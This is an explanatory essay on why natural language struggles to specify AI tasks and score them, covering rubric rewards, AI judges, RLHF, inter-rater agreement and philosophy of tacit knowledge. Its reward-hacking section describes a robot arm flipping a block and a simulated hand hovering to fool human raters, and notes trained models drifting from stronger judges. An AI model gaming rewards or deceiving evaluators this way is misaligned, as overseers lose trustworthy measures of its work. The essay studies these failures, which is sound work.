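# Limits of natural language for setting AI systems tasks and scoring their work

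## What does it take to set an AI system a task in words and score the result?

Most people who use an AI system tell it what to do in ordinary language, in anything from one line to several pages. The system is usually a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. The *specification* is the text that says what the task is and what counts as doing it well. For some requests, a computer can check whether the answer is right, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. Other requests have no answer key, such as judging whether a piece of research is any good or saying what a wine smells like. Developers now set these tasks too, often with another AI system scoring the answers against written criteria, and they train new models on the scores. People therefore use natural language both to tell the system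 what to do and to tell the scorer what to reward, and it can be inadequate for either.

### One request, from prompt to training update

A user might ask a model to "write a good research proposal". The model writes the proposal one word or piece of a word at a time, and because each choice is partly random, the same request yields a different proposal on each run. Whether a proposal meets the request depends almost entirely on the word "good", which the user has not defined.

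Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, built a training system around a similar request, to write a plan for reaching a given research goal. One language model extracted a goal and a list of features that a valid plan must have from each of a set of published papers, and another cut each list to ten. Each item is a *criterion*, a written condition that an answer meets or fails, and the list is a *rubric* (many rubrics also give the criteria weights). One of the goals is to improve the documentation that language models read before they use software tools. Its rubric requires the method to be fully automatic, which the goal also states, and to work out when to stop revising by comparing successive versions, which the goal doesn't mention. The model that writes the plan sees the goal but not the rubric.

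A frozen copy of the original model then reads the plan and the rubric and marks each criterion as met or not. The share of criteria met is the main part of the score. A language model in this role is an *AI judge*. Here it is also the *training judge* (some papers call it the verifier), because its verdicts become the *reward*, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase.

Reinforcement learning uses that number to adjust the model. In this system, the model writes eight plans for the same goal, and the judge scores each one. If the scores average 0.5, the training program changes the model's internal settings to make the word choices in a plan that scored 0.7 slightly more probable and those in a plan that scored 0.3 slightly less probable. It then repeats the process with another of the 6,872 goals in the machine-learning part of the data. The model gets only the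 score, not the rubric's criteria or an explanation of why one plan was better.

Many developers add a brake. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the usual objective, which in simplified form is to maximise

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved since this stage of training began, and τ sets how much each step away costs. The brake is there because an imperfect reward has weak points, and a model that may wander anywhere can find them. Goel and colleagues switched it off to encourage exploration. They did cap each plan at 750 words, since in early runs the plans had grown much longer: a longer plan is likelier to touch on more of the criteria, and AI judges lean towards length anyway.

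### Where the score comes from

The most reliable scores come from exact checks, in which a program compares the answer with a key or runs it through tests. The result is called a *verifiable reward*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual domains as mathematics, code, formal proofs, factual questions that a database can settle, and games. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) draws on the experience of building Terminal Bench, a set of difficult computer tasks for AI agents, to offer a rough test of a specification: two experts who read it should write checks that accept the same answers. "Write a good research proposal" fails this test because one expert would look for a sound control group and another for a new idea. Bercovich tells task writers to reject subjective grading altogether, but an exact check of a proposal can cover little beyond its word limit.

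Many checks, even proper ones, test only necessary conditions. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that failing one of these checks is evidence of an error, but passing them all shows only that no error of the kinds checked for was found.

People can score what programs cannot, but it can take many hours. To compare their trained model with the original, Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes for each judgement, or 225 hours in total. They rated every plan from 1 to 10, where 8 meant a clear plan with only minor mistakes. The original model's plans averaged 7.31 and the trained model's 7.89. Such a rating is a *holistic judgement*, a verdict on the whole answer without separate scores for each criterion. Its weakness is that one person may give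 a 7 to a plan that another would give an 8.

A *pairwise comparison*, in which the judge says only which of two answers is better, needs no shared scale and is easier for the judge than writing a model answer. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgements. On narrower questions, the trained model won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements but only 36.4% on feasibility. The overall preference alone would not have shown that it lost on feasibility. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert notes that the scale for recording preferences also changes the data. He compares a five-point scale, which has a tie in the middle, with an eight-point scale, which forces the judge to pick a side.

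Comparisons by people are too slow to supply a reward for every answer in a training run, so developers fit a *reward model* to them. This is a language model whose final layer puts out a single number. The usual assumption, which goes back to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952, is that each answer has a hidden score r and that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is about 73%, and at two points about 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Liu and colleagues point out that only differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score would leave every probability unchanged. The fitted model can then score answers that no person has seen. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback,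 or RLHF.

RLHF is partly a way to avoid writing the standard down, since thousands of recorded human choices express it instead. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the technique as having emerged for problems that are hard to specify, because a person's preferences are often hard to put into words. The drawback is that a single number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and whatever else influenced the people who chose.

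An AI judge with a rubric again relies on criteria written in words. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts ways of judging by how finely they divide the answer. A judge may give one overall verdict, a score on each of several dimensions, or a yes or no on each of many small criteria. The judge in *Structure Liberates* (2026), for example, scores research proposals from 1 to 5 on eight items, one at a time, and assesses novelty only against a supplied set of papers. One reason to divide the answer is practical, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) argues. If an answer meets six of eight requirements, a single pass or fail discards most of that information, whereas a checklist gives partial credit that the model can learn from.

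AI judging is also cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), judging a 50-step training run on instruction-following tasks cost about 12 dollars. *Autorubric* acknowledges that although anyone can read a rubric score and see where the points came from, no program can confirm that the judge awarded them correctly.

### Why every score is a proxy

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the quality that somebody wants. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) recounts an older case in which designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for a proxy, the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the red block upside down. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward while the quality behind it stays flat or falls. To prevent it, the designers would also have had to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom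 face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Such conditions are easy to leave out because nobody thinks of them until something violates them.

Using human judges does not remove the difficulty. In another of their cases, people watching through a camera gave the reward, and a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be grasping the object.

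For research plans, the score is a less direct measure of the aim. A plan is meant to lead to research that turns out well, but Goel and colleagues did not carry the plans out. They used expert opinion in place of results, a jury of stronger AI models in place of the experts on most goals, and a weaker model in place of the jury during training. In a side result scored by a stronger AI judge, an AI summary of the published paper's solution met only 24.1% of the criteria, while a small model met 29.7% after training. They attribute the low figure to vague summaries that left out important details. If that is right, the score depends heavily on how much a text spells out, which is different from whether the research would work.

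### Four reasons why a task can be hard to verify

A *hard-to-verify task* is one whose result nobody can check cheaply and exactly at the time of delivery. The label covers several different situations.

Sometimes the goal is unclear. Bercovich gives "make this game more fun" as an example of a request to reject. It leaves open who should find the game more fun and how much its difficulty or length may change. More context can solve part of this problem. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls tasks "ideally verifiable" if a checker could settle the answer once someone supplied a missing piece of context. Even with that context, people would still disagree about what is fun.

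Sometimes the goal is clear, but checking whether it has been met can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Whether a treatment plan lowers deaths over five years is a precise question, but answering it takes a five-year clinical trial. A developer cannot release a powerful AI system just to see whether it does serious harm, and *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* calls such tasks "unsafe to verify".

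In other cases people can recognise the right answer but cannot say how they do it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus, which anyone can do even though it is hard to state precisely what makes the answer correct. Similarly, an experienced reviewer may see that a research plan will fail before working out why. Philosophers use the term *tacit knowledge* for knowledge that a person uses but has not stated and perhaps cannot state.

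Sometimes the words describe a private sensation. If a taster writes that a coffee smells of burnt sugar and wet cardboard, a second taster can smell the same cup and compare her description with his own experience, but not with hers.

These cases need different remedies. Time and money will settle the medical question but won't help with the coffee. A research proposal has at least three of these problems, because "good" is vague, running the study is expensive, and reviewers know more than they can write in a form.

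Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear evaluation criteria. They separate fuzzy tasks that people judge well, like the bus, from those where human judgement is systematically wrong. Their historical example of the second kind is the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought must carry light. The physicists could state the idea and largely agreed on it, but it was wrong.

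### Measuring whether judges agree

*Inter-rater agreement* is how often independent judges give the same verdict. The raw percentage flatters them, because two judges who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each judge says yes. Suppose two reviewers, A and B, read the same 100 proposals.

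| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A rejects | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 proposals, so p_o is 0.70. By chance, both would accept 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the proposals and both would reject 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance lowers the score more when one verdict is very common. If both reviewers accept 90% of proposals, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

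For the research plans, Goel and colleagues report a kappa of 0.297 between the majority verdict of their AI jury and the consensus of the experts. If chance agreement was about one half, the jury and the experts gave the same verdict roughly 65% of the time. That is weak agreement for judging any single plan, but it can still be useful when averaged over hundreds, which is how they interpret it. The figure applies to 2025 models, and kappa measures only consistency, so judges can score well while sharing a mistake, as two physicists in 1880 would have done on the existence of the ether.

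### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that no one can train an AI system to do good research, because no one can define good research, could mean any of three things. The first is that words cannot express the standard. The second is that words can express it, but human or machine judges cannot reliably score work against the written standard. The third is that judges can reliably score ordinary work, but their scores stop tracking quality once a model has trained on them.

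Meeting one of these requirements does not guarantee meeting the others. People agree on what counts as a bus without a written definition, so they may all be able to apply a standard that none of them can state. The claim "This plan will cut deaths within five years" is in plain English, but a judge who reads the plan today can only guess whether it is true. The height of a Lego block is easy to state and measure, but it failed as a score as soon as a robot had learned to raise it.

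The study of research plans has some evidence on expression, scoring and training. The experts rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan, so a fair amount of the standard can be put into words, although a list of necessary features may not be sufficient. The kappa of 0.297 is the evidence on scoring. In training, the training judge's scores kept rising after a stronger judge's scores had begun to diverge from them. Measuring agreement before a training run cannot rule out this divergence, because the run changes the answers that the judge will see.

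## Why might a standard of quality resist being written down?

Experienced cooks, chess players and reviewers often judge well without being able to explain how. Philosophers have disagreed about why. Some of their explanations imply that a rubric writer could capture the standard with more work, while others imply that no amount of writing would be enough.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His standard example is recognizing a face. A person can pick out a friend in a crowd of thousands but cannot say how, and a description of the friend's nose, eyes and mouth would rarely let a stranger do the same. The police can draw out some of this knowledge by having a witness choose from pictures of noses and chins, but she still can't say how she matches the pictures to her memory.

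Michael Polanyi thought that scientists depend on tacit knowledge. According to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he held that the hunches and informed guesses behind exploratory work cannot always be stated as propositions.

Whether people could put such knowledge into words depends on what is stopping them. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, sorted the obstacles into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

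Tacit knowledge is *relational* if people could explain it but have not, perhaps because it is secret or because nobody realised that it mattered. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University spent twenty years measuring how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and for a long time Western laboratories could not reproduce the results. The Western scientists grew suspicious, and trust returned only when the two sides made the measurements together. A standard that depends on this kind of knowledge can still be written down, although someone may first have to visit the laboratory and ask questions.

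*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain. Cyclists balance without knowing how. Polanyi could state the physics (for a given lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed), but reading this doesn't help anyone ride. Collins holds that research could in principle make such knowledge explicit, and sometimes it has. In 1985, the Japanese firm Matsushita began developing a home bread-making machine, but its engineers could not get the kneading right. Ikuko Tanaka, from the software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After a year of experiments, the team had a prototype that could do the same.

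People can often score the result of a task without being able to explain how to do it. For example, "rides 100 metres without putting a foot down" is an exact criterion for cycling, and a scorer can apply it without a theory of balance. A task can therefore require tacit skill and still have a simple written standard for its outcome. Writing a standard is harder when judging the outcome also relies on tacit skill.

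Knowledge is *collective* when it belongs to a community and its members pick it up by living in it. Collins's main example is the rules of a language. Balancing a bicycle is somatic, but riding it through a particular city's traffic depends on local conventions about who gives way, which shift over time. Collins says that we don't know how to make such knowledge explicit and can't even envisage how to do it. Of his three kinds, only this one rules out a written standard in principle, and even here his claim falls short of a proof that it can't be done. Much of what reviewers know about research seems collective. A field's practice settles what counts as an adequate control or an interesting question, and because that practice changes, a written account of its conventions will go out of date.

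### Rules still need someone who can apply them

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagines a clever chess player who gives a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim at the right moment, or he may think of it but not see that it fits the position or how to act on it.

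Ryle used a regress argument to reject the view that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers a rule and then follows it. People can consider a rule well or badly, since they must choose a relevant one and apply it sensibly. If doing this well required them to consider a second rule, about how to use the first, then using the second well would require a third, and no intelligent act could begin. At some point, then, people must apply a rule skilfully without consulting another. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) gives an everyday version, in which a reader follows written instructions that involve a screwdriver. The reader must already know what a screwdriver is and how to use one, and if that knowledge also came from instructions, the reader would need to know how to apply those.

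Ryle says it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he names people who extracted the principles of a practice: Aristotle for reasoning, Mrs Beeton for cooking, and Izaak Walton for fishing. But he holds that the practice comes first ("Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed") and that the rules are mainly useful for teaching beginners. The regress therefore leaves room for written standards, but it rules out one that can be applied without skill. "The plan has a suitable control group" is a good criterion for a reader who knows what would be suitable. The author can add a definition for a reader who doesn't, but applying the definition also takes some skill.

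In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's division between skill and factual knowledge. They argue that knowing where the station is, or whom to call, means knowing a fact that answers a question, and that "she knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same grammatical form. On their account, she knows of some way of riding that it is a way for her to ride. They also deny that people must consider a fact before they can use it. Someone who turns a doorknob uses her knowledge that the door opens that way without reciting it, and if all factual knowledge can work like this, the regress never starts. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a later address with the same title as Ryle's, also questions whether there are two types of knowledge here. In Ryle's defense, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* argues that he was attacking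 the idea of a separate inner act of considering truths, and that his critics beg the question when they bring in unspoken mental states instead.

This dispute matters less to someone writing a rubric than one might expect. Stanley and Williamson allow that the cyclist may know the relevant fact only in a practical way, as "this is how to do it", where "this" refers to what she does as she rides. A fact known only in that way is no easier to write down than a skill.

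Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) extends the problem from skill to meaning. A teacher has taught a pupil to count up in twos and has checked his work up to 1,000. When she asks him to continue, he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists that he is doing the same as before. Everything he has seen fits "add two up to 1,000, then four up to 2,000" as well as it fits "add two". The teacher can explain further, but the pupil can take that explanation in an unexpected way too, so no statement of the rule settles how to apply it. Wittgenstein answered that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it. Those who have had the same training and share a practice show that they understand the rule by how they continue.

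This applies to adding two as much as to judging research, so it cannot explain why research is harder to specify. Nearly everyone who knows a little arithmetic writes 1,002 after 1,000, but two experienced reviewers using the same form may disagree about the next proposal. That is a good reason to measure inter-rater agreement, which gives some evidence of whether readers of a rubric apply it in the same way.

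### Qualities that no list of features guarantees

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, argued that some qualities cannot be reduced to criteria that anybody can check. If so, a rubric writer cannot avoid disputes about those qualities by using only such criteria. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can see that a vase is pale pink and slightly curved, but seeing that it is graceful, delicate or garish takes taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice such qualities, not a personal liking. The vase's grace depends on its colours and curves, and critics cite them to explain it, but Sibley claims that no description of them, however full, compels the conclusion that the vase is graceful. He contrasts words like "graceful" with others that work more loosely than "square" but still have conditions for applying them.

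| Word | What a description in checkable terms can settle |
|---|---|
| Square | Four equal sides and four right angles are necessary and sufficient. |
| Intelligent | The list of relevant features is open, but features such as playing chess well count only in favour, and enough of them together settle the matter. |
| Valid contract | Conditions such as offer and acceptance suffice unless something defeats them, such as duress or fraud. |
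| Graceful | No set of features suffices, although some descriptions rule the word out. |

Frank Sibley argues that no description of an object's other features is enough to establish that it has an aesthetic quality such as delicacy. One of his reasons is that the features typical of delicacy, such as pale colour, slimness and lightness, are also typical of insipid or anaemic things, so a vase could have all of them and be merely dull. Another is that the same pale patch may make one painting delicate and spoil another, because the effect depends on the exact combination. More words for shades and curves would not help, and neither would a cabinet full of samples. He does accept that some features can rule a quality out, so a painting that consists only of a few pale blue and grey bars on a fawn ground can't be garish. He also admits some marginal exceptions, such as glassware that is more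 delicate the thinner it is. *Aesthetic Appraisal* defends Sibley's central claim against what it calls specious rebuttals, and holds that aesthetic qualities have complex origins in other features, though no description of those features is sufficient.

Even if Sibley is right, a rubric can include the line "the vase is graceful", and a judge with taste can score vases on it. But the rubric's writer cannot replace that line with others that require no taste and be sure of getting the same verdicts.

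A scorer may also not need certainty. Sibley describes a man without taste who studies other people's verdicts, works out some generalisations and often says the right thing. Sibley objects that the man is guessing, and that a slight change in the object could make his generalisations fail at any time. He might still be good enough to sort ordinary vases. He would be a bad choice if the potters' pay depended on his approval, since that would invite reward hacking.

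Sibley's point about vases applies only partly to research plans. A control group or a clear hypothesis nearly always counts in a plan's favour, much as playing chess well counts towards intelligence. His point seems to apply better to whether the question is deep or the parts of the argument fit together.

### Shared criteria that leave the choice open

Scientists can state criteria for a good theory and largely agree on them. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five: accuracy (agreeing with existing observations), consistency (with itself and with other accepted theories), scope (reaching beyond what it was built to explain), simplicity (bringing order to what would otherwise be confused) and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). He thinks these play a vital role, but gives two reasons why scientists who accept all five can still choose different theories.

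Each criterion is imprecise. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's in that it needed only one circle per planet, instead of two, to explain the broad pattern of planetary motion. But it took no less work to calculate where a planet would be on a given night, which was the astronomers' actual job. Accuracy can also be ambiguous. In eighteenth-century chemistry, the oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in reactions. The rival phlogiston theory, which held that burning releases a substance, hardly addressed those weights, but it explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists comparing the theories' accuracy therefore had to decide which success mattered more.

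The criteria also conflict. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death, and a moving earth contradicted the accepted explanations of how stones fall and water pumps work. A panel scoring the two systems only on accuracy and consistency in 1560 would have preferred Ptolemy's. Kuhn concluded that the criteria work as values, which influence a choice without determining it. Critics accused him of reducing science to mob psychology, but he maintained that scientists choose for good reasons, and that when no criterion can settle each individual's choice, it is wise to trust the collective judgement of people with the right training.

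The philosopher Samir Okasha thinks that the difficulty goes deeper, as *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* recounts. He borrows a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow and puts criteria in the place of voters. Suppose that three criteria rank three theories as follows:

- accuracy: A, then B, then C
- simplicity: B, then C, then A
- scope: C, then A, then B

Suppose three criteria rank A, B and C, and two favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. Counting criteria then ranks the options in a circle. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into one overall ranking while meeting a few modest conditions: if every criterion ranks A above B, the result must too; the order of A and B must depend only on how the criteria rank those two; and no single criterion may always decide. Kuhn thought the criteria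 leave the choice partly open. If Okasha is right, they cannot determine it at all. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* replies by appealing to the subjective element in Kuhn's own account.

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, and a weighted rubric avoids it by using numerical scores. Suppose theory A gets 8 for accuracy and 4 for simplicity, and theory B gets 5 and 8. With equal weights, B wins by 6.5 to 6. If accuracy counts double, A wins by about 6.7 to 6. The criteria and weights are easy to write down, but somebody has to choose the weights, and fixing them in a rubric makes one defensible opinion the standard.

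### Pointing to a case and trusting a judge

A person who can't describe a quality may still be able to point to it. Sibley says that when someone fails to see that a picture is full of energy, critics point out a line or a patch of colour, offer comparisons and metaphors, ask how the picture would look with the yellow moved to the right, repeat themselves and wave their arms. For most of this, the critic assumes that the listener is looking at the picture. Ryle also thought that people acquire skills through exercises, helped by criticism and examples.

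A specification can use the same method by attaching a case and asking for a plan "like this one". The example conveys more than a page of adjectives, but it leaves open which features the new plan should share. The reader may copy the headings when what the writer admired was the research question. Contrasting cases, such as two plans that differ only in their controls, reduce this risk, and so do comments on what makes a case good. Neither removes it, since Wittgenstein's pupil had also seen plenty of examples and still continued the series in a way the teacher didn't intend.

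Another reply is to leave the standard to people's judgment. David Hume observed in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* that people can agree on words without agreeing on what they mean. Everyone praises elegance, simplicity and spirit in writing and condemns affectation, partly because the words themselves express praise or blame. When critics turn to particular works, the agreement vanishes, and it turns out that they meant different things. People would readily agree to a criterion such as "the proposal is elegant and rigorous" for the same reason.

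In "Of the Standard of Taste", Hume says the standard is the joint verdict of qualified judges, who have good sense and delicate perception, have practised in the art, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. Their palates were just as good before the key was found, but they had no way to convince the doubters. Hume compares the general rules of art to the key, since a critic can use them to show a bad judge what he has missed. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* accordingly finds two standards in the essay, the rules and the joint verdict.

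One objection is that we need to know which works are good before we can tell who judges well. Hume answers that whether someone has practice, good sense and freedom from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. This partly answers the objection, but a critic's delicacy is harder to establish than her years of practice. In Hume's wine story, the key found in the barrel confirmed the tasters' judgment. In research, the nearest equivalent would be a reviewer's record of favouring plans that later succeeded, which takes years to build up.

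Qualified judges can also be wrong together, as physicists were about the ether. Hume thought ranking Bunyan with Addison was as absurd as calling a pond as large as the ocean, but many later critics have ranked Bunyan higher. Hume also accepted that some disagreement is nobody's fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can settle which preference is right. If two reviewers disagree because one prefers bold questions and the other careful ones, a better rubric would not make them agree, and averaging their scores would hide why they disagree.

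### Polanyi's paradox and learning from examples

The economist David Autor coined the term "Polanyi's paradox" in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) for the fact that people can do many things whose rules they cannot state. A programmer has to state those rules to write a conventional computer program. Autor used this to explain why computers had replaced a good deal of clerical and production work, where people could write the steps down. Computers had made less headway with work that depends on judgement and persuasion, which is often well paid, or with badly paid work such as cleaning, which requires constant small adjustments to the surroundings. He thought commentators were overestimating how much human labour machines would replace.

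Learning from examples seemed to offer a way round the paradox. Nobody has to define a chair to build a program that recognises one. People label thousands of pictures as showing a chair or not, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. If the program then does well on new pictures, it has learned some of the standard that the labellers applied without stating it. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had learned partly from records of earlier games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Language models have since learned to write persuasive paragraphs, once a common example of tacit skill, and no one had to give them rules of persuasion. They have also learned many of the conventions of language that Collins called collective. That does not refute him, because what they learned is stored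 in billions of numbers that nobody can read as a statement of the conventions.

Someone still has to supply the standard in another form. This was easy for Go, because the rules decide who has won. Labellers could recognise a chair on sight. For research proposals, the examples have to come from reviewers' verdicts or from a stand-in such as publication records. But a set of examples fits more than one rule. If the proposals that reviewers liked were also longer and more confidently written, a model could match the verdicts by learning to prefer length and confidence.

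## Do people judge better or worse when they must state their criteria?

Asking people to write down their criteria may change their judgement. In some experiments, people judged worse after they had given reasons for a preference or described what they had seen. In others, simple formulas with a few fixed criteria predicted better than professionals using their own judgement. Much of the difference comes from who chose the criteria and whether anyone had checked them against results.

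### When giving reasons makes people judge worse

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' ratings of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. *Consumer Reports* had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, describes the procedure. After tasting all five jams, some students listed their reasons for liking or disliking each one, while the others listed their reasons for choosing their degree subject. The experimenters told the first group that the list was only to organise their thoughts, and had them throw it away. Everyone then rated each jam from 1 to 9.

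The students who had written about their degrees ranked the jams much as the experts did, with an average correlation of 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Among those who had analysed their reasons, it was only 0.11. Wilson and Schooler argue that people often don't know why they like something. When they have to give reasons, they pick ones that come easily to mind, such as how chunky the jam is, and base their ratings on those.

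In Wilson and Schooler's second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course, which is closer to using a rubric. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that rating many attributes made students' judgments more moderate, so they distinguished less sharply between good and bad courses.

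The jam study can't support the argument for trusting one's gut, though people often cite it for that. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, points out that most of the students wrote their reasons only after tasting all five jams, by which time they may have mixed up the tastes. In an early version, five students wrote about each jam straight after tasting it and agreed more with the experts, but that is too few students to draw a conclusion from.

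The experts' ranking also came from written criteria. Seven trained tasters had rated every jam on 16 named characteristics, such as sweetness and aroma, and the ranking averaged their scores. The experiment therefore compared criteria that untrained students made up on the spot with a fixed list used by a trained panel. It shows that improvised reasons can mislead people, but not that criteria always do.

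Students may also have different tastes from experts. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided this problem by measuring how satisfied people later were with their own choices. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less pleased with their choice a few weeks later.

Face recognition is a cleaner test because it has a right answer. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then described the robber in writing, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who described him were worse at picking him out of a line-up, an effect known as *verbal overshadowing*. The result fits Michael Polanyi's point that people recognise faces by means they cannot put into words.

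Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, following a plan fixed in advance. Zwaan (2014), who took part, explains that a mistake in the protocol reversed two of the steps, so the laboratories had to run a second round. People who described the robber straight after the video were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than the control group, and those who waited 20 minutes before describing him were 16 points less likely. The original gap was 25 points, according to *Registered Replication Report*, so the effect is real but probably smaller than it first seemed. The robber was in every line-up, so the results could also mean that describing a face makes people more reluctant to pick anyone.

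The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made a bolder claim, which did not survive replication, that people make better complex decisions if they stop thinking about them for a while. In one experiment, participants read about four fictional cars, one attribute at a time and in random order. Of those who then solved anagrams, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who thought about the choice. As The MIT Press Reader notes, the experimenters had decided what "best" meant, in some studies by giving cupholders as much weight as fuel economy. A later experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction, as about 60% chose the best option whichever method they used.

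### When a formula beats the expert

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a person looks at the information and reaches a verdict, with mechanical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines the information so that the same facts always give the same answer. He found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he chose them, on questions such as which patients would recover and which prisoners would reoffend. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the professionals or better.

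*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared professionals' predictions about human health and behaviour with predictions made by mechanical rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the professionals were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%. More experienced professionals did no better against the rules. Professionals did relatively worse when the information included an interview, although many of them would have considered the interview their best source.

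Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed how crude a rule can be and still win. A linear model multiplies each measure by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × (measure 1) + w₂ × (measure 2) + …

Researchers usually choose the weights that best fit past outcomes. Dawes also tried putting all the measures on a common scale and giving them equal weight. The table shows how well each set of predictions correlated with what happened.

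| Judges and what they predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: whether patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Psychology students: other students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Admissions committee: later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

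Weights fitted to only a few cases sometimes do worse than equal weights on new cases, because the fitting picks up chance patterns that do not recur.

The formula imitating the judges is the most relevant to written standards. Researchers built it by finding the weights that best reproduced a judge's past predictions, without asking the judge to explain anything. It predicted better than the judge did, mainly because it applied the judge's own policy the same way every time. So people can have usable criteria that they have never stated and do not apply consistently. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to measure and knowing whether higher or lower is better, but bad at combining the measurements.

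Meehl accepted that a person sometimes knows something a formula leaves out. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, someone who has heard that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that clinicians who may overrule a formula find too many such exceptions and usually lose accuracy.

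Stating criteria can help people even without a formula. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he redesigned the Israeli army's interviews of recruits in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression, which predicted little. He had them ask factual questions about six traits, such as punctuality, and score each trait before starting the next. When the interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, he let them finish by closing their eyes and giving an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the old interviews had, and the final intuitive score did just as well.

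### Where the criteria come from

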